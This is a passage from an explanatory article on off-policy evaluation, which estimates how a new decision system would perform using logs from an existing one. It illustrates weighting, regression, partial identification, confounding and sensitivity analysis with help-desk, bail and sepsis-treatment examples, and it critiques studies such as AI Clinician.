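These are worst cases, and adding a condition such as Bellman completeness rules them out. For linear models, *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the error, both of which depend on how much the candidate's situations differ from those in the log. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) bounds the error using a measure of this mismatch estimated from the log. Neither result provides a way to check from the log whether the recorded state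 was complete.

### How the methods compare in tests

Early comparisons favoured whichever new method exploited the structure of the test problem. Jiang and Li used Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, and ran 100 steps per trajectory. Their doubly robust method beat per-decision weighting, with and without self-normalisation, for all four candidate policies. Liu and colleagues tested visit ratios on a simulated taxi with 2,000 states and got estimates almost as accurate as those from running the candidate policy itself. As trajectories got longer, these estimates improved, while those from products of weights got worse.

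A more recent comparison, Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, is less encouraging for fitted Q-evaluation. They used four simulated problems with small numbers of states and logs of only 4 to 160 trajectories. The table shows the average absolute error, in different units for each problem:

| Method | Grid navigation | Tumour treatment | Vehicle dispatch | Sepsis treatment |
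|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised per-decision weighting | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.98 | 2.33 | 13.25 | 0.47 |
| Simulator fitted to the log | 0.95 | 1.69 | 1.37 | 0.21 |
| Yu and colleagues' pretrained network | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

Per-decision weighting beat fitted Q-evaluation on three of the four problems, and by a factor of 23 on vehicle dispatch. With so few trajectories, many combinations of state and action never appear in the log, and fitted Q-evaluation has to extrapolate their values. The ranking could easily change with larger logs.

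The pretrained network did best in every test. Yu and colleagues trained it on thousands of simulated problems of the same kind, whose true values they could calculate. Much of its accuracy comes from that training and not from the log. When they retrained it to work without a log, its error rose only from 0.79 to 0.81 on grid navigation and from 0.07 to 0.09 on sepsis. The network is useful if the simulated problems resemble the real one, which is hard to confirm for a new system.

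### A language model that recommends sepsis treatment

A November 2026 study by Pei, Bo and colleagues, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, shows these difficulties with real patients. It describes a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a language model reads the patient's measurements and assigns a probability to each of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The system draws eight proposals from these probabilities. A separate model, the critic, predicts each proposal's long-run value, sets aside less certain predictions where it can, and picks the proposal with the highest predicted value.

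Pei and colleagues calculated the exact probability of each final recommendation so they could compute importance weights. They had to estimate the clinicians' propensities, because hospital records don't contain them. They evaluated the system on the records of 500 intensive-care patients held out of training, with about ten decisions per patient. The reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step.

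The effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. Pei and colleagues limited each step's ratio to between 1/20 and 20, and 47% of the ratios hit one of these limits. Removing the limits barely changed the estimated value, but the estimate still relied on very few relevant patients.

Even a simpler model that only imitated the clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.46. A mean squared weight of about 1.7 per step would be enough to cause this over ten steps, since 1.7¹⁰ is about 200.

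Weighting alone clearly could not give a usable estimate, so the results depend heavily on fitted Q-evaluation. Pei and colleagues use the self-normalised doubly robust estimate as their main one and report fitted Q-evaluation beside it. They argue that weighting fails because of noise and regression fails because of extrapolation, so agreement between the two is more informative than either alone.

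| Policy | Doubly robust | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| The new system | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| Random treatment | −1.498 | 0.395 |

Both methods favour the new system over the clinicians. The doubly robust estimate of its advantage is 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The methods' agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would give, because both rely on the same fitted Q predictions. The doubly robust method uses weighted outcomes to correct those predictions, but by the later decisions the correction rests on very few patients. The correction can go badly wrong, as it did for random treatment, where the estimate is below −1, a value no policy can have.

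The clinicians' policy provides a rough check on fitted Q-evaluation. All the clinicians' weights are 1, so their doubly robust value should be close to the average outcome in the records. The fitted Q-evaluation estimate for them is 0.10 lower, a gap nearly as large as the 0.118 advantage the method gives the new system. The comparison would still hold if the method underestimated both policies by the same amount, but the records can't show whether it did.

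The results also provide little evidence about treatments that clinicians rarely gave to similar patients. Pei and colleagues fitted the evaluation models separately from the critic, but on the same training patients. If a treatment looked good in those patients by chance, the critic would tend to choose it and the evaluation would tend to overrate it. The 95% intervals don't account for this, because Pei and colleagues resampled patients without refitting the models. They also acknowledge that unmeasured clinical factors may affect the estimates, and call for a prospective evaluation before any clinical use.

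In a second test, on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, they simplified the choice to five vasopressor levels and blended each policy with a model of the local clinicians' behaviour. They chose the blend so that, in validation data, the effective sample size was at least about 10% of the number of patients at every step. This made the weights usable, but the estimate applies to the blend, not the system. The blend's estimated advantage over the clinicians was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172.

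## What can be said about actions the live system never took?

The methods so far need an incumbent that sometimes takes the actions the candidate prefers. Suppose instead that the help desk's incumbent always sends A to its 1,000 customers. The log then gives A's success rate, 0.6, but leaves B's success rate completely open. If we call that rate p, the candidate's value is

V(π) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8p = 0.12 + 0.8p

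Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, the desk can conclude only that the candidate's value is between 0.12 and 0.92, and a longer log wouldn't narrow that range. The incumbent's value is 0.60, so the candidate could be far worse or far better.

When a candidate system would take actions that the log doesn't contain, statisticians say the log doesn't identify the candidate's value, because different values would produce the same data. Finding the range of values that fit the data is called partial identification. In 1990, the economist Charles Manski proposed ranges that assume only that the reward has a known minimum and maximum. The width of such a range here is the candidate's probability of taking an unlogged action times the difference between the maximum and minimum rewards.

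A more cautious candidate that sends B only 5% of the time would have a range of 0.57 to 0.62. This limits the possible damage to three percentage points, but the desk still can't tell whether the change would be an improvement.

### Estimates that hide the gap

Shadow runs usually lack support because most live systems follow fixed rules or pick the option a model scores highest. Support then fails wherever the candidate might choose a different action. It also fails if the candidate can take actions that didn't exist when the log was collected.

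The standard estimators still produce a number. IPS gives 0.12 with a tiny standard error, as it did for the log that happened to contain no B replies, because it counts the reward from every B reply as zero. Natsubori and colleagues give the size of the resulting bias. For each unlogged action, multiply the candidate's probability of taking it by the average reward it would earn, then add up the results. The bias here is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

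Counting a missing outcome as zero is pessimistic only if zero is the worst possible reward. Suppose the desk scores a solved problem as 0 and an unsolved one as −1. IPS now gives −0.08, which corresponds to a success rate of 0.92, so the candidate looks far better than the incumbent on the same data. Other estimators make other assumptions:

| Method | Estimated success rate | Implied assumption about B |
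|---|---|---|
| IPS, rewards of 1 and 0 | 0.12 | It never works |
| IPS, rewards of 0 and −1 | 0.92 | It always works |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.60 | It works as often as A |
| Doubly robust | 0.12 + 0.8 × the model's prediction for B | The model's prediction is right |

The doubly robust method can't correct errors in the model's prediction here, because there are no B outcomes to compare it with. Checking the average weight would still reveal the problem.

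### Bail decisions and lenient judges

When several people make the decisions, their disagreements can supply some of the missing outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), described the problem of missing outcomes in American bail decisions, and Kleinberg and colleagues published a related study in 2018. Both studies addressed it by using courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, where some judges are more lenient than others.

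Their method, called contraction, can be illustrated with invented numbers. A lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 fail to appear in court, while the strict judge releases 700, of whom 100 fail to appear. A computer model ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk and picks the riskiest 200 to jail, which leaves 700 free. The court's records show the outcomes for all 900. If the 200 include 80 of the 150 who failed to appear, only 70 failures remain, so the model does better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

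*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that the two bail studies found algorithms can outperform some judges, but it calls contraction a heuristic. It analyses the problem using the assignment to a judge as an instrumental variable, which is a variable that changes the decision and affects the outcome only through that decision.

This condition may not hold exactly for bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that judges set a bail amount, and that defendants who pay it have a financial reason to return to court. If the strict judge also sets higher amounts, the defendants released by the two judges have different incentives to return, so the comparison reflects more than the choice of whom to release.

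Contraction also can't measure what the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed would have done if released. In the example, the model keeps those 100 in jail and adds 200 more, so the good result depends on the judge's decisions as well as the model's. On its own, the model might release some of the 100, and nobody knows what those defendants would do. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, describes how the researchers simulated several possibilities for such defendants. They also chose a setting where the law tells judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, because a judge with other goals could look bad at prediction while making sensible decisions.

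The same idea could work at a help desk with human agents. If the desk assigns messages at random and a few agents tend to send B, the desk can learn from their customers how well B would work for everyone, provided the agents don't differ in other ways, such as how fast they reply.

If all the decision-makers agree, there is no such variation to use. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes treating their agreement as evidence. If experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, the method fills in the bad outcome they presumably expected. This is reasonable when the experts are right, but it can't reveal a mistake they all make, and correcting such mistakes may be the best reason for wanting a new system.

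*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compared several ways of filling in missing outcomes when training models to predict failure to appear. The choice of method affected results at least as much as the choice of model, and each method relied on assumptions that could not be verified from the data. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes newer methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues that improve on the common heuristics and estimate the relevant measures more efficiently.

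### Assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes

Sometimes the incumbent sends B, but never to the customers in question. Suppose a fixed rule sends B to customers who have had an account for at least a year and A to newer ones. Half of the customers are new, with account ages spread evenly between zero and one year. A works for 60% of the new customers, and B works for 70% of customers with older accounts, regardless of account age, so the incumbent's value is 0.65. The log shows only that a candidate that sends B to everyone would have a value between 0.35 and 0.85.

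Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow such ranges by assuming that the average reward of an action changes gradually from one kind of case to another:

|μ(x₁) − μ(x₂)| ≤ L × d(x₁, x₂)

Here μ(x) is the action's average reward in situation x, d is the distance between two situations, and L is the fastest rate at which the average reward can change with distance. This limit on the rate of change is called a Lipschitz condition. Subtracting L times the distance between a logged case and an unlogged one from the logged case's estimated reward gives a lower bound for the unlogged case. The method uses the highest of these lower bounds, or the lowest possible reward if that is higher. For the upper bound, it adds L times the distance instead and uses the lowest result, or the highest possible reward if that is lower.

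If L = 0.2 per year, B works for between 50% and 90% of brand-new customers, and for between 60% and 80% of those who joined six months ago. Averaged over all the new customers, its success rate is between 60% and 80%, so the candidate's value is between 0.65 and 0.75. The candidate is therefore at least as good as the incumbent if B's success rate changes by no more than 20 percentage points per year of account age.

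Khan and colleagues recommend that an evaluator start from what the candidate has to achieve, rather than from a fixed value of L. The evaluator then finds how large L can be before the guarantee fails, and asks whether the true L could be larger.

They tested the bounds on 16,628 visits from an hour of Yahoo's randomised news data. They discarded some visits to imitate an incumbent that showed certain users only the more promising half of the articles. The candidates would show all the articles to some of those users. Depending on the candidate, 4.3% to 16.8% of the visits lacked support. With L = 1, the bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than bounds assuming only that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

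That value of L is fairly permissive, since it lets the click probability go from 0 to 1 over the full range of a single user feature. The bounds were still much narrower because many users without support were similar to users with it. A reward model alone overestimated the candidates' click rates.

The log can show that a value of L is too small, but not that it is large enough. If B's estimated success rate changes quickly among the older customers, L has to be large enough to allow that change. The success rate might change faster still among new customers, for example if B refers to a menu that people discover only after a few months. The method also needs a sensible measure of distance between cases. When cases have hundreds of features, most cases are far apart, and the bounds become too wide to help.

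The bounds don't allow for chance error either. In a test on biological data with 1,000 rows, even the range without a smoothness assumption contained the true value, or missed it by at most 0.01, only 75% of the time, because its ends were estimates. With 10,000 rows, that rose to 99%.

### The ICU-Sepsis benchmark

Missing support can also affect the tests used to compare methods. ICU-Sepsis is a simulated treatment problem built from intensive-care records, with 713 patient states and 25 possible treatments. Survival is worth 1 and death 0, so a policy's value is its survival rate. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 state-treatment combinations appear more than 20 times in the records. For the other 87%, what happens next in the simulation had to be invented.

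By default, the benchmark uses a mean rule, which assumes that a rare treatment works like the average of the common treatments for that state. It also offers a terminate rule, under which a patient given a rare treatment dies. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) shows how much the choice of rule matters. Under the mean rule, choosing treatments at random gives a survival rate of 0.780, about the same as the clinicians' 0.782. Under the terminate rule, the rate falls to 0.008 for random treatment and 0.416 for the clinicians. The clinicians' rate falls because they have a 48% chance of giving a patient at least one rare treatment.

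Alif and colleagues use the two rules as the ends of a range. Nothing is worse than death in this benchmark, so the terminate rule gives a lower bound whatever the rare treatments do. Without further assumptions, the upper bound is the value if the first rare treatment always saved the patient. It equals the lower bound plus the probability of ever giving a rare treatment. For the clinicians this is 0.416 + 0.476 = 0.892, and for random treatment it is 0.997.

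The mean rule lowers the upper bound, but it assumes that giving a rare treatment once, and then following the policy as usual, is no better than giving the average common treatment. Alif and colleagues call this assumption "no hidden benefit". A comparison of two policies counts as certified if one policy's lower bound is above the other's upper bound.

To see how much a comparison depends on the assumption, they add a sensitivity parameter, κ:

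upper bound = mean-rule value + κ × (upper bound without assumptions − mean-rule value)

The parameter κ limits how much hidden benefit there may be, from none at κ = 0 to as much as is logically possible at κ = 1. A comparison's breakdown value is the largest κ at which it still holds.

Take two versions of a learning method called BCQ. One uses only common treatments, so its value is 0.8034 under any rule. The other sometimes uses rare ones, and has a mean-rule value of 0.8015 and an assumption-free upper bound of 0.8382. The first version is certified as better only if

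0.8034 > 0.8015 + κ × 0.0367

which fails once κ is above about 0.05. In other words, the ranking could be wrong if the rare treatments raised the second version's survival rate by just 0.2 percentage points. By contrast, the best possible policy that uses only common treatments has a value of 0.8751, so it beats the second version even at κ = 1.

Alif and colleagues applied this test to policies trained on 50 simulated datasets. Among the pairs where at least one policy might use rare treatments, few comparisons survived:

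| κ | Comparisons certified |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46.3% |
| 0.1 | 24.9% |
| 0.25 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 6.6% |

Doctors often have good reasons for avoiding a treatment, so "no hidden benefit" may be plausible in intensive care. But that assumption can rule out the improvement a candidate is meant to provide. For the help desk that always sends A, the terminate rule gives the candidate 0.12, the mean rule gives 0.60, and the assumption-free upper bound is 0.92. "No hidden benefit" would mean B is no better than A, so the candidate could never beat the incumbent.

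In a sepsis simulator where the researchers knew the truth, none of 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong when the certificates used the exact effects of the common treatments. The mathematics guaranteed most of these, but 41,907 depended on the assumption. In another set of simulations, where rare actions had hidden benefits, 68% of the comparisons that needed the assumption were wrong. The breakdown value helped identify the errors, since only 3% of the comparisons that needed the assumption and had a value above 0.5 were wrong.

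A real log provides only estimates for the common treatments. With estimates in the sepsis simulator, 10.6% of certified comparisons were wrong, and most of the wrong ones were between policies that never used rare treatments. With 2,000 to 10,000 simulated patients, bounds that rigorously allowed for chance error covered at least 94% of the possible range and certified no comparisons.

### Asking an expert or a language model

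Another approach is to ask an expert what would have happened. Tang and Wiens proposed this for medical data in 2023 and called the experts' answers counterfactual annotations. A doctor looks at a patient who got one dose and estimates the reward that another dose would have earned. Later work combined the annotations with a doubly robust estimator to reduce the harm from bad ones, but collecting them is expensive because it takes doctors' time.

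In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) used language models instead. They studied hospital patients who received potassium or concentrated salt solution through a drip. They gave a model a summary of the patient's condition and some medical guidance, and it predicted the patient's blood potassium or sodium level after a different dose. A fixed formula turned that level into a reward, which was 1 within the normal range and fell gradually outside it. The researchers then fitted a reward model to the real and predicted outcomes together.

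To test the method, the researchers used records of patients who got low doses to estimate the average reward under the higher doses that other patients got. They then checked the estimate against those other patients' actual rewards. Annotations reduced the typical error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When the researchers split the patients by sex instead, the two groups had received similar doses, and the annotations made little difference.

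These large gains are relative to a weak baseline, a linear regression that had to extrapolate from low doses to high ones. The problem also suits the method, because doctors understand fairly well how blood potassium responds to a dose, and the reward depends on one measurement. Predicting whether a patient will survive if given a rarely used treatment is much harder, and Mandyam and colleagues leave such complex outcomes to future work.

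The benefit levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. Mandyam and colleagues suggest stopping when the real and annotated cases together cover the possible doses about equally. That is a sensible way to save money, but it doesn't check whether the annotations are accurate. If a language model predicts that reply B works 80% of the time, the help desk's estimate will approach 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.76, however many customers the model annotates. In Mandyam and colleagues' tests, using two language models was no better than using the better one alone.

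The accuracy of the annotations is also hard to check for doses that patients never received, where it matters most. Mandyam and colleagues compared the language models' predictions with real blood levels, but only for doses that patients had received. A model could predict those levels well and still be wrong about doses that doctors avoid.

### Actions that are new to everyone

Kishimoto and colleagues distinguish deficient actions, which the live system never takes in some situations, from new actions, which it never takes in any. The smoothness method can help with a deficient action, such as a reply that only older customers have received, by extending their outcomes to other customers. A new action has no outcomes to extend, so the information has to come from similar actions.

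Suppose the desk has logged a plain reply that works 50% of the time, the same reply with an apology (55%), and the same reply with a link to a repair tool (65%). The candidate would include both the apology and the link. If the two effects add up, as in the earlier example of film thumbnails, the new reply should work 70% of the time. But if the apology makes the message so long that people miss the link, the true figure could be below 65%, and we couldn't tell that from the log.

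The method by Kishimoto and colleagues weakens the assumption by allowing some features to interact, but the log must then contain the combinations of those features. To allow for an interaction between the apology and the link, the desk needs outcomes for replies that had both, so that combination is no longer new.

Data from elsewhere can help if another organisation has already tried the action. The method by Natsubori and colleagues, which groups similar hospitals, can evaluate a treatment that the target hospital has never used, as long as some hospital in the group has sometimes given it to similar patients. The estimate is right if the reward model has the same error at the target hospital as at the others. The target hospital can't check this for the new treatment because it has no outcomes from it. In their experiments, Natsubori and colleagues grouped the data sources by average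 reward, which generally worked well. But a new treatment could still work differently at two hospitals with the same average survival rate, for example if only one of them has the staff to monitor its side effects.

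## What if the log does not record why each action was chosen?

At the help desk, software picks each reply at random with known probabilities, so nothing about a customer can influence the choice. Doctors choose a treatment after seeing the patient, and they don't record everything they notice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, gives the example of a clinician's "gestalt", or overall impression. If an unrecorded impression guides the treatment and also reflects the patient's chance of recovery, the log is confounded.

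### When doctors treat the sickest patients most

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severely ill. A drug raises everyone's chance of survival by ten percentage points. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones:

| | Got the drug | Survived | No drug | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
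| All | 500 | 330 (66%) | 500 | 370 (74%) |

The drug helps both groups, but the bottom row makes it look harmful, because most of the patients who got it were severely ill.

If the log records severity, importance weighting corrects for this. The propensity of the drug is 0.8 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones. The estimate for a candidate that treats everyone is therefore (240/0.8 + 90/0.2)/1,000 = 0.75, the correct value. If the log omits severity, the propensity appears to be 0.5 for everyone, and the estimate is 0.66. The estimate for a candidate that never gives the drug is then 0.74 instead of the true 0.65. Since 70% of patients survive under current practice, the hospital would conclude that it should stop using the drug, even though the drug improves survival.

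The warning signs from earlier sections don't appear here. The average weight is exactly 1, and the effective sample size is an adequate 500. A longer log would give the same wrong answers. The doubly robust method also fails, because its reward model and its propensities both omit the same factor.

A log can leave out some details about patients. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that it can merge different kinds of case without harm exactly when they have the same importance weight for every relevant action. For the candidate that treats everyone, a treated severe case has a weight of 1.25 and a treated mild case has a weight of 5, so the log has to distinguish them. If we knew that half the patients were severely ill and how often doctors treated each group, but not which patients were severely ill, the candidate's value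 could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.79.

### Estimating a doctor's propensities

Hospital records don't contain propensities, so researchers have to estimate them from what doctors did with similar patients. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used a nearest-neighbour method. For each patient, it finds the most similar situations in the data and counts how often doctors chose each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

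These estimates need to be well calibrated, meaning that doctors choose each treatment about as often as the model predicts. Errors matter most for rare treatments, because the weight is calculated by dividing by the propensity. If the true propensity is 0.05 and the model's estimate is 0.10, the patient counts half as much as they should. The same 0.05 overestimate for a true propensity of 0.50 lowers the weight by only 9%.

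Errors also multiply over time. Sun and Tang followed patients for up to 80 hours, or 20 decisions at four-hour intervals. If the model's propensities were 10% too low at each decision, the final weight would be about eight times too high. Self-normalising would cancel the error if it were the same for every patient. If it affected only the severely ill, they would be weighted about eight times too heavily relative to everyone else.

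Sun and Tang also tried a neural network for the propensities, but it gave a low effective sample size, so they report only results from the nearest-neighbour version. But a larger effective sample size doesn't mean the propensities are more accurate. A model that gives every patient similar propensities tends to produce moderate weights, and so a larger effective sample size, even if doctors treat those patients very differently.

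Good calibration doesn't rule out confounding either. In the hospital example, the propensity of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for the recorded data because half the patients got the drug.

### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

If we can't rule out a hidden factor, we can calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. A common approach limits how far the true propensity can be from the estimated one, using odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't):

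1/Γ ≤ (true odds of the action) / (estimated odds of the action) ≤ Γ

At Γ = 1 there is no hidden influence. For each larger Γ, the analyst looks for the possible values of the true propensities, within the limits Γ sets, that are least favorable to the conclusion.

In the hospital's log, never giving the drug appears better than current practice, with an estimated survival rate of 0.74 against 0.70. The 0.74 comes from 130 deaths among the 500 untreated patients, each given a weight of 2. In the worst case, the patients who died were of a kind that doctors seldom leave untreated, so each should count for more, up to the largest weight the limits allow, 1 + Γ. At Γ = 1.31, the advantage disappears, because the 130 deaths then stand for 130 × 2.31 ≈ 300 deaths in 1,000 patients, the same as under current practice.

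That value of Γ means true propensities between 0.43 and 0.57 instead of 0.50 for everyone, which is a small difference for a doctor's judgement to make. In this example, severity moves them to 0.2 and 0.8, or Γ = 4. The help desk's result would be just as fragile if a person had chosen the replies. The candidate's estimated advantage, 0.68 against 0.61, could disappear at Γ = 1.31, where reply B's true propensity varies between about 0.08 and 0.13 instead of 0.10 for every customer.

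Two papers from 2020 extend this analysis to sequences of decisions. Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou calculate the range of values a policy could have in a long-running process by searching over all the visit ratios that fit both the log and the limit on hidden influence. Hongseok Namkoong and colleagues show that if a hidden factor can affect every decision, even a small influence can badly bias the estimate. Shifting the probability of a logged action from 0.50 to 0.43 changes one weight by about 15%, but ten such shifts change the product by a factor of four. Namkoong and colleagues therefore also derive bounds for cases where the hidden factor directly affects only one decision, such as the first treatment a patient gets. These bounds can be narrow enough to use, but relying on them requires knowing that the hidden factor did not directly affect the other decisions.

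Analysts can't determine the true Γ from the log, but they can get a rough idea of its size by removing a recorded factor, such as age, and seeing how much the estimated propensities change. If a smaller shift than that would overturn the conclusion, the conclusion deserves little confidence.

An E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017, summarises the sensitivity in a single number. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole observed effect. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

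E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the hospital's log, 34% of treated patients died compared with 26% of untreated ones, so RR is 1.31 and E is 1.94. A factor that was roughly twice as common among treated patients and roughly doubled the risk of death could therefore explain the drug's apparent harm. Severity is strong enough, since severe cases are four times as common among the treated and at least 2.5 times as likely to die.

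### AI Clinician

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how they trained it on 17,083 intensive-care patients from Boston, divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks, and assigned each block to one of 750 patient states.

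The researchers later summarised their evidence in a trial registration, Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*. The estimated value of AI Clinician's strategy was on average reliably higher than that of human clinicians. In a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest when doctors gave the doses the system recommended, and rose as their doses diverged from those. The researchers estimated that the system could achieve a 10% relative reduction in mortality, which would save over 1,000 lives a year in the UK.

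The comparison of matching and non-matching doses is weak evidence, because confounding can easily produce the same pattern. In the hospital example, 74% of patients whose treatment matched a policy of never giving the drug survived, compared with 66% of the rest, yet that policy is the worst one. A sepsis patient who gets far more fluid than usual is probably unusually ill. A system that recommended ordinary doses would therefore disagree with doctors most often about the patients most likely to die.

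The 2018 paper estimated the strategy's value with self-normalised importance weights, so the result depends on estimated propensities and on a complete record of what the doctors knew. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, notes that the paper reports neither an effective sample size nor a check by fitted Q-evaluation, the regression method that predicts long-run value.

Other critics questioned the design. In *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) call its reward simplistic. The reward depends only on whether the patient died within 90 days. Some other sepsis systems included clinical risk scores in the reward but weighted them differently, so their estimated gains are hard to compare. In 2019, Jeter and colleagues objected that four-hour blocks could hide rapid changes in a patient's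 condition.

Imperial then planned two studies in hospitals. The first, XP1, received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022, according to Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*. The study ran the system in shadow mode at two London hospital trusts, with a target of 15 participants. Doctors who weren't treating the patients were to write down the doses they would give, before and after seeing the system's recommendation, and then rate the recommendation on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The researchers also planned to record how often the necessary data were available and how often the software failed.

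The second study, XP2, would put the system on bedside computers in four intensive-care units. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 planned participants, counting both doctors and patients. The doctors would say whether a dose seemed appropriate, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically.

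That last question is a good way to find recommendations that doctors consider dangerous, but neither study was designed to measure whether patients do better. XP2 has no comparison group, and its stated purpose is to prepare for a large randomised trial that would measure this. The doctors' ratings can't show whether patients do better either. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which tested doctors' reactions to safe and unsafe recommendations in a simulated ward, acknowledges the argument that sepsis resuscitation has no ground truth against which to judge a dose.

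Neither registration lists any results, and none appear to have been published. Imperial College London last updated the XP2 entry in February 2023, when it expected the study to finish that June, and the study's status is now "unknown". XP1 did take place, since the XP2 registration describes it in the past tense. But the estimated 10% reduction in mortality is still based on historical records.

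### When the cause appears after the effect

Nearly all later sepsis studies copied AI Clinician's four-hour blocks. Such blocks hide detail, and they can also make a cause look like an effect. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) found this problem in records of intensive-care patients on insulin drips, in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at 9:10 and raises the insulin at 9:20. If the block runs from 8:00 to 12:00, a common method pairs the insulin with the readings from the previous block, so the high reading that prompted the change looks like a result of it.

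When a reading and the insulin adjustment that followed it fell in the same block, this reversal happened in over 70% of cases, even with one-hour blocks. Averaging within blocks also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar. So a hospital can record exactly why a doctor acted and still end up with confounded data, because preparing the data removes the reason from the situation the doctor faced.

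To measure the consequences, Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients. The US drug regulator accepts this simulator as a substitute for animal tests. They generated treatment records with irregular gaps between decisions, then used three learning methods to train systems on the original records and on resampled versions. Finally, they ran those systems in the simulator.

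With four-hour blocks, every system did worse than the policy that had generated the data, and up to 60% worse than systems trained on the original records. Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate on the original records, but on the resampled data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the systems achieved. An evaluator who used the same blocks for training and testing would therefore have had no warning that the systems performed poorly.

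The simulated gaps between decisions were random and didn't depend on the patient's condition. In a real ward, doctors check unstable patients more often, so the size of the effect could be quite different. Sun and Tang compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours on real sepsis records. One- and two-hour blocks gave the best and most stable results overall with one training method, but the pattern changed with another. Sun and Tang had to judge the policies by off-policy evaluation, so they can't confirm which block length would be best for patients.

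### A gain that disappeared in stroke patients

Rhee's August 2026 study shows how a result can pass a standard sensitivity check and still be unreliable. Using the records of 44,894 patients from 20 South Korean hospitals, a system learned to choose among six combinations of anti-clotting drugs and statins, first in the acute phase of a stroke and again at discharge. The reward was based mainly on the patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead).

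The effective sample size was about 94, and the largest weight was almost 10¹⁵. Weighting was clearly hopeless, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation and tried several versions of the reward:

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability after three months | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability relative to prediction | 0.0033 | 0.13 |
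| Disability and deterioration relative to prediction | 0.0025 | 0.29 |

(The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real difference.)

For the last two rows, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. For the last row, Rhee also adjusted the deterioration penalty to account for the predicted risk of deterioration. The predictions explained 70% of the variation in disability. In Rhee's interpretation, the original reward mostly measured how ill patients were on arrival, and the evaluation wrongly counted some of this as a benefit of treatment. Rhee calls this "reward-embedded confounding".

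The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Treatment can't change what was known on admission, so subtracting a prediction based on it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. With a perfect evaluation method, a given policy's gain over the doctors would be the same with or without the subtraction. If the gain changes, either the regression hadn't properly separated severity from treatment, or something else changed too.

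The adjusted reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery, and the system trained on it chose different treatments. We can tell the treatments differed because the system's effective sample size, which doesn't depend on the rewards, was 2.5% of the number of patients instead of 0.2%.

A second comparison, which uses disability after one year, avoids the problem with the extra penalty and bonus. In that comparison, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004 after the adjustment. So severity probably explains much of the apparent gain, but the exact share is uncertain. The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, but that is too little to explain the drop.

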